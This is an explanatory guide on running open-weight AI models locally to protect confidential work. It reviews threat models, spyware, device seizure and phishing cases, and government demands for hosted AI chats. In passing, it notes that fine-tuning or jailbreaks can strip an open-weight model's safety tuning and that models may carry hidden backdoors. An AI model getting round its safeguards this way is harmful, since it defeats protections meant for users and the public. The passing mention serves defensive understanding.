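# Running open-weight AI models locally to protect confidential work: a guide for journalists, lawyers and activists

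## Open-weight models and the reasons for running them locally

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most people who use AI use a hosted service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which runs the model on a company's servers. A local model runs on a computer that the user, or the user's organisation, controls. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI*, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released models on looser terms. Groups that train journalists, lawyers and human rights workers now suggest local models for documents that could get somebody surveilled, sued or jailed.

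### What the user downloads

A language model is a large network of connections, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each connection counts. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers as the model processes text. *Running open LLM models*, from the British civic-technology charity mySociety, explains that the final weights are the trained model. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model.

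The model file needs a runtime, a program such as llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio that loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. Runtimes differ in ways that matter for security. For instance, Ollama runs as a small server that other programs can query, while mySociety chose to run llama.cpp inside a single script, so it stops when the script stops.

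Most people who run models on a laptop also depend on quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about a quarter of that at 4 bits, which can determine whether a model fits on the machine. Quality usually falls much less than file size. According to mySociety, this is because fine precision matters mostly during training, when the numbers change in tiny steps, and a rounded version is good enough once the network works.

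Safety tuning is training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. A company that hosts a model can add other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining these safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards built into the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that fine-tuning (further training) or a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safety tuning forbids) can defeat the built-in safeguards of an open-weight model.

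Whether removing a model's tuning is a loss depends on what the tuning was for. DeepSeek's R1 model refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but Perplexity AI could retrain it to answer them because its weights were public. Nobody outside Google or OpenAI can retrain those companies' flagship models in this way.

Companies often call such models "open source", and the label is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that people be free to use, study, share and modify an open-source AI system. Weights alone don't meet this definition. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, auditors can't repeat the model's development or find out where a bias entered. mySociety's examples of fully open models are OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus, whose makers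 also published the training data and recipes. Both kinds run offline, so the difference matters little for privacy. It matters more for trust, because outsiders have a much harder time working out what went into an open-weight model, including any backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger).

### The people and the jobs

Investigative reporters often have more leaked files or public records than they can read, and keyword search fails them because they can't guess the words the documents use. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, built a search assistant out of small open-weight models. It summarises the collection, plans and runs five to seven searches, scores the results and merges the good ones into a brief with a citation for every claim. They tested it on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, using material that included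 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, and a typical run took two to three hours. They consider cloud-based research tools "fundamentally unsuitable" for sensitive investigations.

Transcription is probably the more common use. Martin Shelton, who writes the newsletter in which the Freedom of the Press Foundation published *The S in LLM stands for security*, doesn't want to go back to spending four hours typing up a one-hour interview, but he may process confidential conversations offline.

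Lawyers want to use AI models to summarise, interpret and draft text, but they must keep their clients' information confidential. *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025), from the Illinois ARDC, the commission that registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, therefore divides AI tools into "third-party managed" tools, which pass client data into somebody else's control, and "self-managed" tools.

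Activists and human rights groups hold testimonies, case files and the personal data of people at risk, and they often work across languages. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026) recommends that dissidents use Google's TranslateGemma, a family of open models covering 55 languages, because it lets them translate on their own machines. On a larger scale, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) uses AI to extract dates, names, places and categories such as "canine" or "spit hood" from millions of pages of Californian police records, and hand-checks random samples to measure how reliable the results are.

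### One memo, two routes

Suppose a reporter wants a one-page summary of a leaked ministry memo, saved as a PDF. One copy is already in the downloads folder, and another is probably in the mailbox or messaging app it came through. Those copies exist whichever kind of model the reporter picks.

With a hosted service, the reporter logs in, uploads the file and types the request. Encryption in transit stops the internet provider from reading the memo, though the provider can still see that this computer contacted an AI company, and when. That protection ends at the company's servers. Most stand-alone AI tools lack end-to-end encryption, which would prevent the company itself from reading the memo. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Using AI safely as a journalist* notes that the company may also receive account information, a device identifier, an IP address and the time of submission, so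 it may hold the memo alongside a record of who uploaded it and from where.

The service also saves the exchange in the account's chat history. A "temporary" chat is still stored, but for less time. The period is 72 hours for Google's Gemini and 30 days for ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, last reviewed in August 2026. Staff may read some conversations to check quality, and the company may train later models on the text. *Should AI Write My Headline?* (Navaroli, 2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, cites Stanford researchers who found that all six of the large developers they studied appeared to train on users' chats by default. If the reporter reached the model through another product, such as a meeting notetaker, that product's maker may also hold a copy.

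Any of these copies can leak, and several have. *Artificial Insecurity*, a series by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, describes cases. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories open to anyone on the internet. An attacker got OpenAI users' names, email addresses and location data through an outside analytics supplier. Browser extensions, many of which advertised "AI protection", harvested eight million people's prompts and answers in the browser, before any company's privacy policy could apply. Courts and police can also demand stored chats.

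With a local model, the reporter opens the runtime and gives it the PDF. The runtime loads the weights from disk, turns the memo's text into numbers and computes the summary, all without a network. The text sits in working memory while the model runs, and if memory runs short the operating system may write part of it to disk. The runtime may also save the conversation in a history file and keep logs. The summary becomes another document, and if the reporter's folders sync to a cloud backup, the memo reaches a company's servers. A document-search setup leaves more files on the laptop. The system that Hagar and colleagues built writes plain-text files at every stage so that an editor can audit it, and anyone who seizes the laptop can read them too.

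A local model can still leak confidential material if the user lets it call other tools. A web search, for example, sends the query to a search company, and the query may include a revealing phrase from a memo. To check whether software runs its AI locally, EFF suggests disconnecting the computer from the internet and seeing whether the AI feature still works. This test doesn't rule out a program that sends data back once the connection returns.

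### Who wants the memo, and what can go wrong

How much this matters depends on who is after the memo. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting. EFF's *Your Security Plan* builds one from six questions: what to protect, from whom, how bad a failure would be, how likely an attack is, how much trouble the user will go to, and who the user's allies are. EFF distinguishes what an attacker can do from what it is likely to do. For example, a phone company can access all its customers' call records but is unlikely to post them online to embarrass somebody.

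If the ministry is likely to seek a court order against the AI company, a local model helps because the company never receives the memo, though the ministry could still go after the email provider or the reporter. If the ministry is more likely to search the reporter's flat at dawn, a local model does not help, and its history file may make things worse. In either case, spyware on the laptop can read the screen. A colleague who pastes the same memo into ChatGPT also undoes the reporter's precautions, which is a good reason to ask EFF's question about allies.

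Security specialists sort possible damage under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), written for the American standards agency NIST, defines confidentiality as restricting information to those with authority to see it, integrity as guarding it against improper change or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. The argument for running models locally is mostly about confidentiality.

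Integrity means that the weights and the runtime are the files their makers released. Access Now also uses the term to cover whether the answers are right. Running a model on a laptop does not make its answers more accurate, and small models may do worse, or at least less predictably. Hagar and colleagues scored the invented claims in each report by severity, with one point for a minor claim and three for a critical one. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B averaged 1.5 points per report on the golf-course documents and 22.5 on a collection about AI and the environment, apparently because it added material from its training that was not in the files. Qwen 3 14B scored 2 or lower on both.

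Availability gets less attention, but for some groups it is the main reason. HRDAG's *The Technology Freedom Cooperative Offers Civil Society New Independence from Big Tech* (2026) opens with reports, which Microsoft disputes, that the company closed the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after American sanctions. HRDAG and four partner organisations now use only open-weight models on their own servers, so that no company can withdraw a model halfway through an analysis. They rely on the fact that nobody can recall a released model, which Özcan and colleagues count among the dangers of open weights. A local model also keeps working when a government shuts off the internet. Depending on a single laptop is risky, however, and HRDAG and its partners keep copies of their data in several countries.

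### The advice, and the work that comes with it

The recommendations are fairly consistent, though some are more hedged than others. A technologist at ProPublica, the American investigative newsroom, commenting on Matthew Hutson's *Nature* article *Forget ChatGPT*, wrote that reporters should keep everything except public data away from hosted services, because these "might leak identifying information about sources". In *HRF's AI and Individual Rights Newsletter*, Craig Vachon of the Human Rights Foundation told readers worried about state surveillance to keep sensitive material out of AI altogether or to use "thoroughly vetted, offline, and self-hosted" models. Navaroli calls a local model "the option with the least risk" for unpublished drafts but adds that such models are not common. EFF says more cautiously that running a model locally "tends to be the most privacy protecting way to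 use an AI tool", and it endorses no particular product.

These arguments concern where the data goes, and on that point they are sound, since a company can't hand over or leak a memo that it never received. None of the people making them compares how often users of hosted and local models have lost a source or a case. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) credits local models with "the highest degree of privacy" but notes that personal hardware can run only the smaller and less capable ones. HRDAG reports that hosting its own models takes a lot of money and staff time, and a foundation grant paid for much of its hardware.

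The Illinois lawyer regulator, ARDC, gives the most detail on the work that users take on. It writes that self-managed tools keep client data away from third parties but carry "the heaviest operational burden". The firm has to configure the machine securely, control who can use it, and check that the model files are genuine, because malicious models have turned up on widely used download sites. It also has to handle encryption, delete old data and logs, monitor the system and install security updates. A hosted service employs people to do this work, but a freelance reporter has to do it alone.

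Running a model locally means the AI company doesn't hold the documents, but the user takes on the security work the company would have done. Whether this makes a particular reporter, lawyer or activist safer depends on whether the company is more likely to fail at protecting the documents than they are at maintaining their own machine.

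## How journalists, lawyers and activists have been attacked

Someone can obtain a reporter's documents through the device that holds them, the online account that backs them up, software the reporter installs, or a company that stores a copy. Running a model locally removes one of those companies, the AI provider. In most of the cases documented by investigators, the attackers targeted the device or the account, and those attacks work just as well against someone who has never used a hosted AI service.

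Most of the evidence comes from a few university and human rights laboratories that examine phones and computers for people who suspect an attack.

### Spyware

Spyware is a program that an attacker secretly installs on a device to read its contents. Several companies sell it to governments, mainly for use on phones. The hardest kind to avoid is "zero-click" spyware, which infects a phone without the owner tapping a link or opening a file.

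Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Graphite. In 2021 one of its senior executives told *Forbes* that it would sell only to governments that respect fundamental rights, a contrast with NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the better-known Pegasus. *Virtue or Vice?*, a March 2025 report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested that claim. The researchers started with a tip about a single internet domain, whose server used unusual security certificates. They searched for the same unusual features elsewhere and matched 150 certificates, which let them map servers that probably belonged to Paragon and its customers. They gave the map to Meta, and Meta's WhatsApp then found and blocked a Graphite zero-click attack. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned the holders of about 90 accounts.

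Three Italians who got the warning let the researchers examine their Android phones. Francesco Cancellato edits Fanpage.it, a news site that had reported on links between extremists and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia founded Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. Caccia's phone had a trace that both the researchers and WhatsApp attribute to Graphite, recorded on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025. Casarini's had the same trace, recorded on 23 December. The researchers did not find it on Cancellato's phone, but cautioned that Android logs are too incomplete for its absence to rule out an infection.

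Italian prosecutors have since confirmed that Cancellato was hacked too, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’* reports that the prosecutors dated the attacks on him and the two activists to the early hours of 14 December 2024. That is eight days before the earliest trace Citizen Lab had found on either activist's phone.

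Graphite hides inside apps that are already on the phone. Citizen Lab found evidence on Caccia's phone that it had infected two apps besides WhatsApp, including a popular messaging app. Graphite reportedly gives its operator access to the messaging apps but not the whole phone. That is enough to get around end-to-end encryption, because an app has to decrypt a message before the phone's owner can read it.

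iPhones were vulnerable as well. For Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, a follow-up in June 2025, the researchers examined the phones of two journalists whom Apple had warned that April. One was Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage.it's Naples newsroom, and the other asked to stay anonymous. The anonymous journalist's phone had contacted a server that matched the pattern for Paragon's servers, and the same iMessage account appeared in both phones' logs. Each customer of a spyware company normally has its own infrastructure, so the researchers concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists. Apple closed the hole in iOS 18.3.1.

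An Italian parliamentary committee acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia. The committee judged this lawful, which the activists dispute, according to Rijtano (2026) in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*. When prosecutors confirmed Cancellato's case, they had not identified the attacker and had found no evidence linking the attack to Italy's domestic intelligence agency. In November 2026 it emerged that forensic analysts had found advanced spyware, apparently not Graphite, on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, spokesperson for the rescue organisation Sea-Watch, as Biselli (2026) reports in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie*.

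Attackers have targeted at least 14 people in Serbia since the beginning of 2026, according to *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* by SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group. They include student activists, an opposition member of parliament and an opposition local councillor. Twelve people came forward in August after Apple warned them. Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on one of their phones. The other eleven cases rest on Apple's warning, which it sends only when it is highly confident that somebody targeted the phone. The remaining two of the 14 had versions of NoviSpy, an Android program that somebody has to install by hand.

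The confirmed Pegasus infection came through iMessage in December 2025 or January 2026, and the phone's owner would have seen nothing. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) explains that a Pegasus operator can do anything on the phone that its owner can, including reading notes, photos and encrypted messages, and can also switch on the microphone and camera. Jelena Kontić, a student who works on the movement's campaign in villages, told a press conference that she was "the first victim of Pegasus in 2026", according to European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026).

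Police had confiscated one of the two phones infected with NoviSpy while they questioned its owner, a member of the student movement. Amnesty International's Security Lab confirmed the infection and found that NoviSpy's makers had rebuilt it to avoid detection. The other infection came to light after a television channel, Informer, disclosed private Viber messages from the phone live on air. The version of NoviSpy found in 2024 sent stolen data to a server at an address belonging to Serbia's Security Information Agency, according to SHARE Foundation. Reuters could not determine who was responsible for the 2026 infections, and neither the Serbian government nor NSO immediately answered its questions (Vicens, 2026, *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*).

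Some Pegasus attacks require the target to click a link. In February 2025, two Serbian investigative journalists received Viber messages containing links from an unknown number. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) ties the links' domain to Pegasus with high confidence. The journalists suspected an attack and took their phones to Amnesty.

Krzysztof Brejza was running the campaign against Poland's ruling party when Pegasus infected his phone. He told Rijtano that the operators got 85,000 messages covering ten years of his life and found nothing against him. He also said they altered some of the conversations, which national television then broadcast. If his account is right, the attack compromised the accuracy of his records as well as their confidentiality.

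In 2022 Citizen Lab and the human rights group Front Line Defenders examined the phone of Hala Ahed, a Jordanian human rights lawyer, and found that someone had hacked it with Pegasus spyware in March 2021. A later investigation with Access Now found 35 more infections among Jordanian lawyers, activists and journalists. Attackers reinfected some of the phones up to nine times, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Hacking a lawyer's phone can also expose clients' confidential messages.

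These programs ran on phones, whereas most people run local models on laptops, which gives some protection. If a reporter moves a leaked memo to a laptop and deletes it from the phone, spyware that infects the phone later may not find it. But sources mostly write to phones, and a spyware operator who can read the messages will often learn who sent the memo without having to read it. If someone runs a model on the phone, Pegasus can read the conversation, however private the model is.

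### Seized devices

Forensic extraction also targets the device, but the attacker must physically have it. Police connect a seized phone to a specialist tool, which either bypasses the lock or uses a passcode they already have, then copies the contents. These can include photos, chats, files, saved passwords, location history and sometimes data the owner tried to delete. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells such tools to police forces around the world.

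Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (January 2026) examines four phones that Jordanian authorities had seized and later returned. The three iPhones and one Android phone belonged to two political activists, a student organiser and a human rights defender. The researchers also obtained three court records from prosecutions under Jordan's 2023 Cybercrime Law. All seven cases date from late 2023 to mid-2025, during protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza.

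All four phones still had traces of Cellebrite's tools. Two of the iPhones had recorded a USB connection to a machine whose identifier also appears in files that Cellebrite has digitally signed. The third iPhone had a crash log that listed a Cellebrite process for guessing passcodes. The Android phone's log showed that somebody installed a Cellebrite package a day after the seizure and deleted it shortly afterwards.

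The student organiser had refused to give officers the passcode, so they unlocked the phone by holding it to the student's face. After leaving prison, the student collected the phone and found its passcode on tape stuck to the back. The researchers could not work out how the police had got the passcode. The phone had also restarted the day before the extraction, which should have made it harder to open, because a phone keeps more of its contents encrypted after a restart until someone unlocks it.

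According to the court records, police sometimes took far more data than they needed and sometimes got none. In a youth activist's case, they only needed to show that the phone was logged in to a particular social media account. They copied the phone's data anyway, including passwords and emails, and found no trace of the account. A citizen journalist did not volunteer a passcode, and the tool failed to get past it. Another activist's two devices required a face scan, and the examiners gave up. The human rights defender was convicted and fined 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) after officers took screenshots of the person's posts on X by hand, without any special tool.

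Police can seize a laptop as easily as a phone, along with the local model's history file stored on it. FBI agents took laptops when they searched the home of the *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson in January 2026. A seizure can also expose hosted chats, because an extraction tool can copy saved passwords. Citizen Lab advises anyone whose device has been in police custody to change the password of every account that was on it.

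### Phishing

In a phishing attack, the attacker tries to get into the target's account by sending a message that seems to come from a trusted person or service. The message links to a fake login page, which sends whatever the target types there to the attacker.

In April 2026 Access Now described a campaign against two critics of the Egyptian government. Mostafa Al-A'sar is a journalist who spent nearly four years as a political prisoner and now lives in exile in Canada. Ahmed Eltantawy edited a weekly paper, sat in parliament, and in 2023 announced a run for president against Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. In October 2023 and January 2024 the attackers impersonated people and services to try to get the two men's Apple and Google logins. Al-A'sar entered his credentials after a message that appeared to come from Apple, but stopped and asked for help when a two-factor notification reported a login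 attempt from Egypt. Eltantawy never responded to the lure. The attackers did not get into either man's accounts.

The attackers probably did better in Lebanon. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in the region, investigated the case of a prominent Lebanese journalist who asked to remain anonymous. *Rotten Apple* (Ghandour, 2026) reports that a message sent through Apple's messaging app on 19 May 2025 led to the takeover of the journalist's Apple account, and that the attackers then added their own virtual device to it. Two more attempts over WhatsApp that week failed, but they let SMEX see how the fake login page worked. The page collected the username, password and two-factor code as the target typed them, and the attackers could take over the account about 30 seconds after the target submitted the password. Codes that users type in are therefore weak protection, and Access Now recommends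 security keys or passkeys instead.

It isn't known who paid for the campaign, and hiring hackers makes it easier for a client to deny involvement. Lookout, a mobile security company, linked the Egyptian attacks to BITTER, a hack-for-hire group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as having suspected ties to the Indian government. Access Now believes the same group was behind the Lebanese attack. The victims' nationality and the login attempt from Egypt both point towards the Egyptian government, but Access Now doesn't consider this enough evidence to name a government. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks* (2026) likewise refers only to "unidentified entities".

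Eltantawy's case also shows that attackers can use more than one method against the same person. Citizen Lab had found that somebody targeted his phone with Predator, another commercial spyware program, between May and September 2023. The phishing began a few weeks later.

An Apple or Google account may hold years of email, contacts, backups and synced folders, including a copy of a confidential memo that a reporter forgot about. Running a model locally doesn't protect any of that, but it slightly reduces what an attacker can steal, because anyone who takes over a Google account also gets the Gemini chats saved in it.

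### Tampered software

An attacker can also hide malicious code in a program that the target wants. In March 2025 senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, which represents Uyghur groups in exile, received an email that seemed to come from a partner organisation. It asked them to download and test Uyghur-language software. The email linked to a working copy of UyghurEditPP, a real open-source text editor, to which the attackers had added a backdoor.

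The backdoor first sent its operators the Windows computer's name, username, network address and operating system version. They could then copy files from the computer, put new ones on it, and run extra modules. Citizen Lab never obtained one of those modules, so the full extent of what the attackers could do is unknown (*Weaponized Words*, 2025). The malware was not very advanced, but the attackers disguised it carefully. The developer of the genuine editor had worked with the Congress before, and someone had registered web addresses imitating his username as early as May 2024.

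The investigation began because Google warned members of the Congress that government-backed attackers had targeted their accounts. The alerts did not include the reason they were sent. Gmail had sent the email to spam, where members noticed it because the warning had made them watchful. Citizen Lab had not seen this backdoor before. It attributes the campaign to actors aligned with the Chinese government, based on their choice of targets, methods and servers.

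The attackers phished their targets with a doctored copy of the editor and left the developer's own release untouched, so anyone who downloaded it from the official page would have avoided this attack. *Spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes a recent Italian case in which the whole program was fake. An app called FirmaDigitale promised asylum seekers updates on their applications from the Interior Ministry, but it could intercept conversations and gave access to the phone. The company that made it supplies the Italian police, it reports.

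This is the attack route where a local model adds risk, because the user has to find and install a runtime and a model file, and either could be a doctored copy. People who work in a language that big companies serve badly have the most reason to try a tool a stranger recommends. Citizen Lab notes that common word processors lack standardised support for Uyghur, so the community relies on a few volunteers' programs. An attacker could use a "private" translation model as bait in the same way.

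### How many cases, and which ones investigators miss

No one knows how often journalists, lawyers and activists are attacked, because the published figures cover only known cases and count different things. Of the roughly 90 accounts that WhatsApp warned about Graphite spyware, 61 belonged to European journalists and members of civil society, according to Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. Citizen Lab thinks the 90 are probably a fraction of all Graphite's targets. Apple said it sent spyware warnings to users in 110 countries on 13 August 2026 and has now warned people in more than 150, but it did not disclose how many people it warned or their occupations.

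Jordan has the most detailed record, but even that has wide gaps. Citizen Lab and its partners have publicly identified 39 cases of Pegasus targeting between 2019 and 2023. They have described seven Cellebrite cases and know of dozens more. Jordan's National Centre for Human Rights counted 2,928 prosecutions under a single article of the Cybercrime Law in about a year. The police presumably took some of those people's phones temporarily, but nobody outside the government can say how many they took or copied.

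Investigators see only the devices that people bring them. Most people bring one in because a company has warned them, since phone owners usually can't detect spyware themselves. Citizen Lab writes that most of its Italian cases would have stayed hidden without alerts from WhatsApp and Apple. Known cases therefore over-represent phones and attacks that large platforms can detect. Some protection also comes from the same kind of company that a local-model user is trying to avoid. Google's alert exposed the Uyghur campaign, but no comparable company watches for attacks on people running a model offline on their own laptop.

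Even when someone hands over a device, the evidence may be gone. Phones overwrite their logs, and Paragon tries to delete its traces. The Lebanese journalist contacted SMEX six days after the first attack, when little evidence of it was left. A factory reset, which is many people's first instinct when police return a phone, will probably destroy whatever remains.

Spyware victims rarely learn who ordered the surveillance. Rijtano spoke to victims in five European countries and found that state secrecy in Spain and Hungary prevents victims there from learning who spied on them or why. Convictions have come only in Greece, where four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold the Predator spyware, were convicted in February 2026. Their sentences are suspended while they appeal, and the people who ordered the surveillance remain unidentified.

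Government demands for data held by companies barely appear in this record, but that doesn't mean they are rare. When a government makes a company hand over someone's emails or AI chats, this leaves no trace on the person's phone for a forensic laboratory to find, and the company may be under orders not to tell its customer.

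## What a hosted AI service can disclose

Evidence about government demands for AI chats comes from the AI companies' own figures, court papers, and a handful of warrants that judges have unsealed. Judging by these sources, police and other agencies still ask for very few people's chats, though OpenAI received about twenty times as many requests in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2024. The largest known order to hand over chats came from a civil court, at the request of news publishers.

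### What the company holds

OpenAI divides the data it may have to hand over into content and non-content. Content is the text and files that people put into its services and the answers they get back. Non-content is information such as a user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history. American law also treats login times and IP addresses as non-content. Non-content records can identify the person behind an anonymous account.

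A company may also hold information that the user never typed. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and rights groups. In that discussion, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that AI companies may keep inferences about users drawn from their conversations. Agents, which are models that can act through tools, increase the exposure. An agent connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials.

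Other people can also give a hosted service confidential material. If a source asks Meta's AI assistant to summarise a WhatsApp chat with a reporter, the summary passes through Meta's servers whether or not the reporter agrees, according to Access Now. The reporter can prevent this only by turning on a privacy setting in each chat separately.

A government can't obtain all of this. O'Shaughnessy noted that it depends on whether the company keeps the data and can link it to a particular user, so the retention terms matter a great deal. On a consumer account, chats stay in the history, and even temporary ones stay on the servers for the 72 hours or 30 days that EFF lists. An organisation with a business account has its own contract, and its administrator can often set how long chats last. Under a zero-retention agreement, the company processes the prompt, returns the answer and undertakes to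 store neither. AI companies mostly offer that to organisations that connect their own software to the models, which leaves out the average freelancer. The customer also has to trust the company to do what it promised, and should check the contract for exceptions covering safety investigations and legal orders. (Confidential computing, which runs the model in a hardware-isolated part of a server, is an attempt to depend less on that trust.)

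Deleting a chat helps only if the user does it before a legal demand arrives. An American agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while it applies for a subpoena or warrant, and OpenAI will extend that by another 90. A court can order a company to keep all its users' chats, including deleted ones. In June 2025, Ars Technica's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reported such an order in the copyright case described below. While an order like that stands, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view, but the company keeps it and lawyers in the case could obtain it.

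### Requests from governments

American investigators mostly use two kinds of legal demand, subpoenas and search warrants. A subpoena is a written order to hand over records, which a prosecutor or agency can usually issue without asking a judge. A search warrant requires investigators to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and it must describe what they may take.

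OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, accepts a subpoena for non-content data but requires a warrant or its equivalent for prompts, files and answers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks the law requires this anyway. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that prompts and answers are "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that covers stored email. It reasons that courts have treated search queries and web forms that way for years, and that it doesn't matter if a machine is at the other end. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a conference panel of lawyers who broadly agreed, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the statute's definitions are dated. Unlike OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI doesn't commit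 to requiring a warrant for prompts. Its policy asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without any court process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The agency requesting the data has to explain why there is no time to get a subpoena or warrant.

OpenAI may accept a foreign government's legal process directly if it would be binding in that country and is consistent with American law and international human rights norms. Otherwise, the foreign agency has to use a treaty or a similar channel to get the data through American legal process. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires Irish authorities to have a judge's order and in most cases expects police from other countries to go through Ireland.

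OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the newest request counts, for January to June 2026, and its earlier reports give how many requests led to a disclosure. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes similar reports. The table shows OpenAI's figures for four of the five half-years since January 2024, with disclosures in brackets where it has listed them.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
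|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 8 (6) | 29 (18) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled between the last two reporting periods, and requests for non-content data nearly tripled. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed something in response to 62 of 75 content requests (83%), but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests, though its two content requests covered eight accounts. It also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts, which may be followed by warrants.

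Growing use of ChatGPT explains part of the rise. Investigators also learn from one another what a company can provide, as Pfefferkorn observes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. In 2016, Google got its first "geofence" warrant, a demand for the identities of people whose phones were near a certain place. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The table leaves out national security demands, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic reports a year late, and its latest figure is between 0 and 99 for all of 2024.

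Companies also hand over data that nobody has demanded. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo does not say which countries received them or how many led to charges. OpenAI says it refers cases that pose an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and trained staff review what its automatic filters flag. In one case, OpenAI passed a user's data to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies the charge and complains that investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. Journalists and lawyers who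 work on violent extremism or child abuse have reason to wonder how an automatic filter would treat their files.

Non-content requests deserve more attention than they get, because an agency can make them with very little oversight. The ABA Journal reported on Jon, an American who wrote a four-sentence email to a federal prosecutor. Google then told him that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed his account information, and men with badges later knocked at his door. This was an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge's approval. The department doesn't have to publish how many it issues, and experts believe the number is in the thousands or even tens of thousands a year, according to The Daily Beast's *Department of Homeland Security Goons Use Bonkers Secret Weapon*. Jon's case didn't involve AI, but a ChatGPT account has a name and often a payment card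 attached, and OpenAI's policy lists a subpoena as sufficient to get them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about a demand for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. A user who gets that notice in time can ask a court to block the demand. If a court has ordered the company to keep quiet, the user learns of the demand after the disclosure, when the order expires.

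### Searches that begin with a prompt

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a warrant that, unlike most, did not name a suspect's account. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*, called it the first known federal warrant to ask OpenAI for user data.

Homeland Security investigators had been trying since 2019 to identify an administrator of at least 15 dark-web forums, some of which carried child sexual abuse material. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and pasted some prompts and answers into their chat. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another had produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A.". The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account behind these exchanges and provide its other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, but heise's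 *Precedent* explains that the agents did not need it because the suspect had already revealed enough in the forum chats, including a father's service in Afghanistan and seven years living in Germany.

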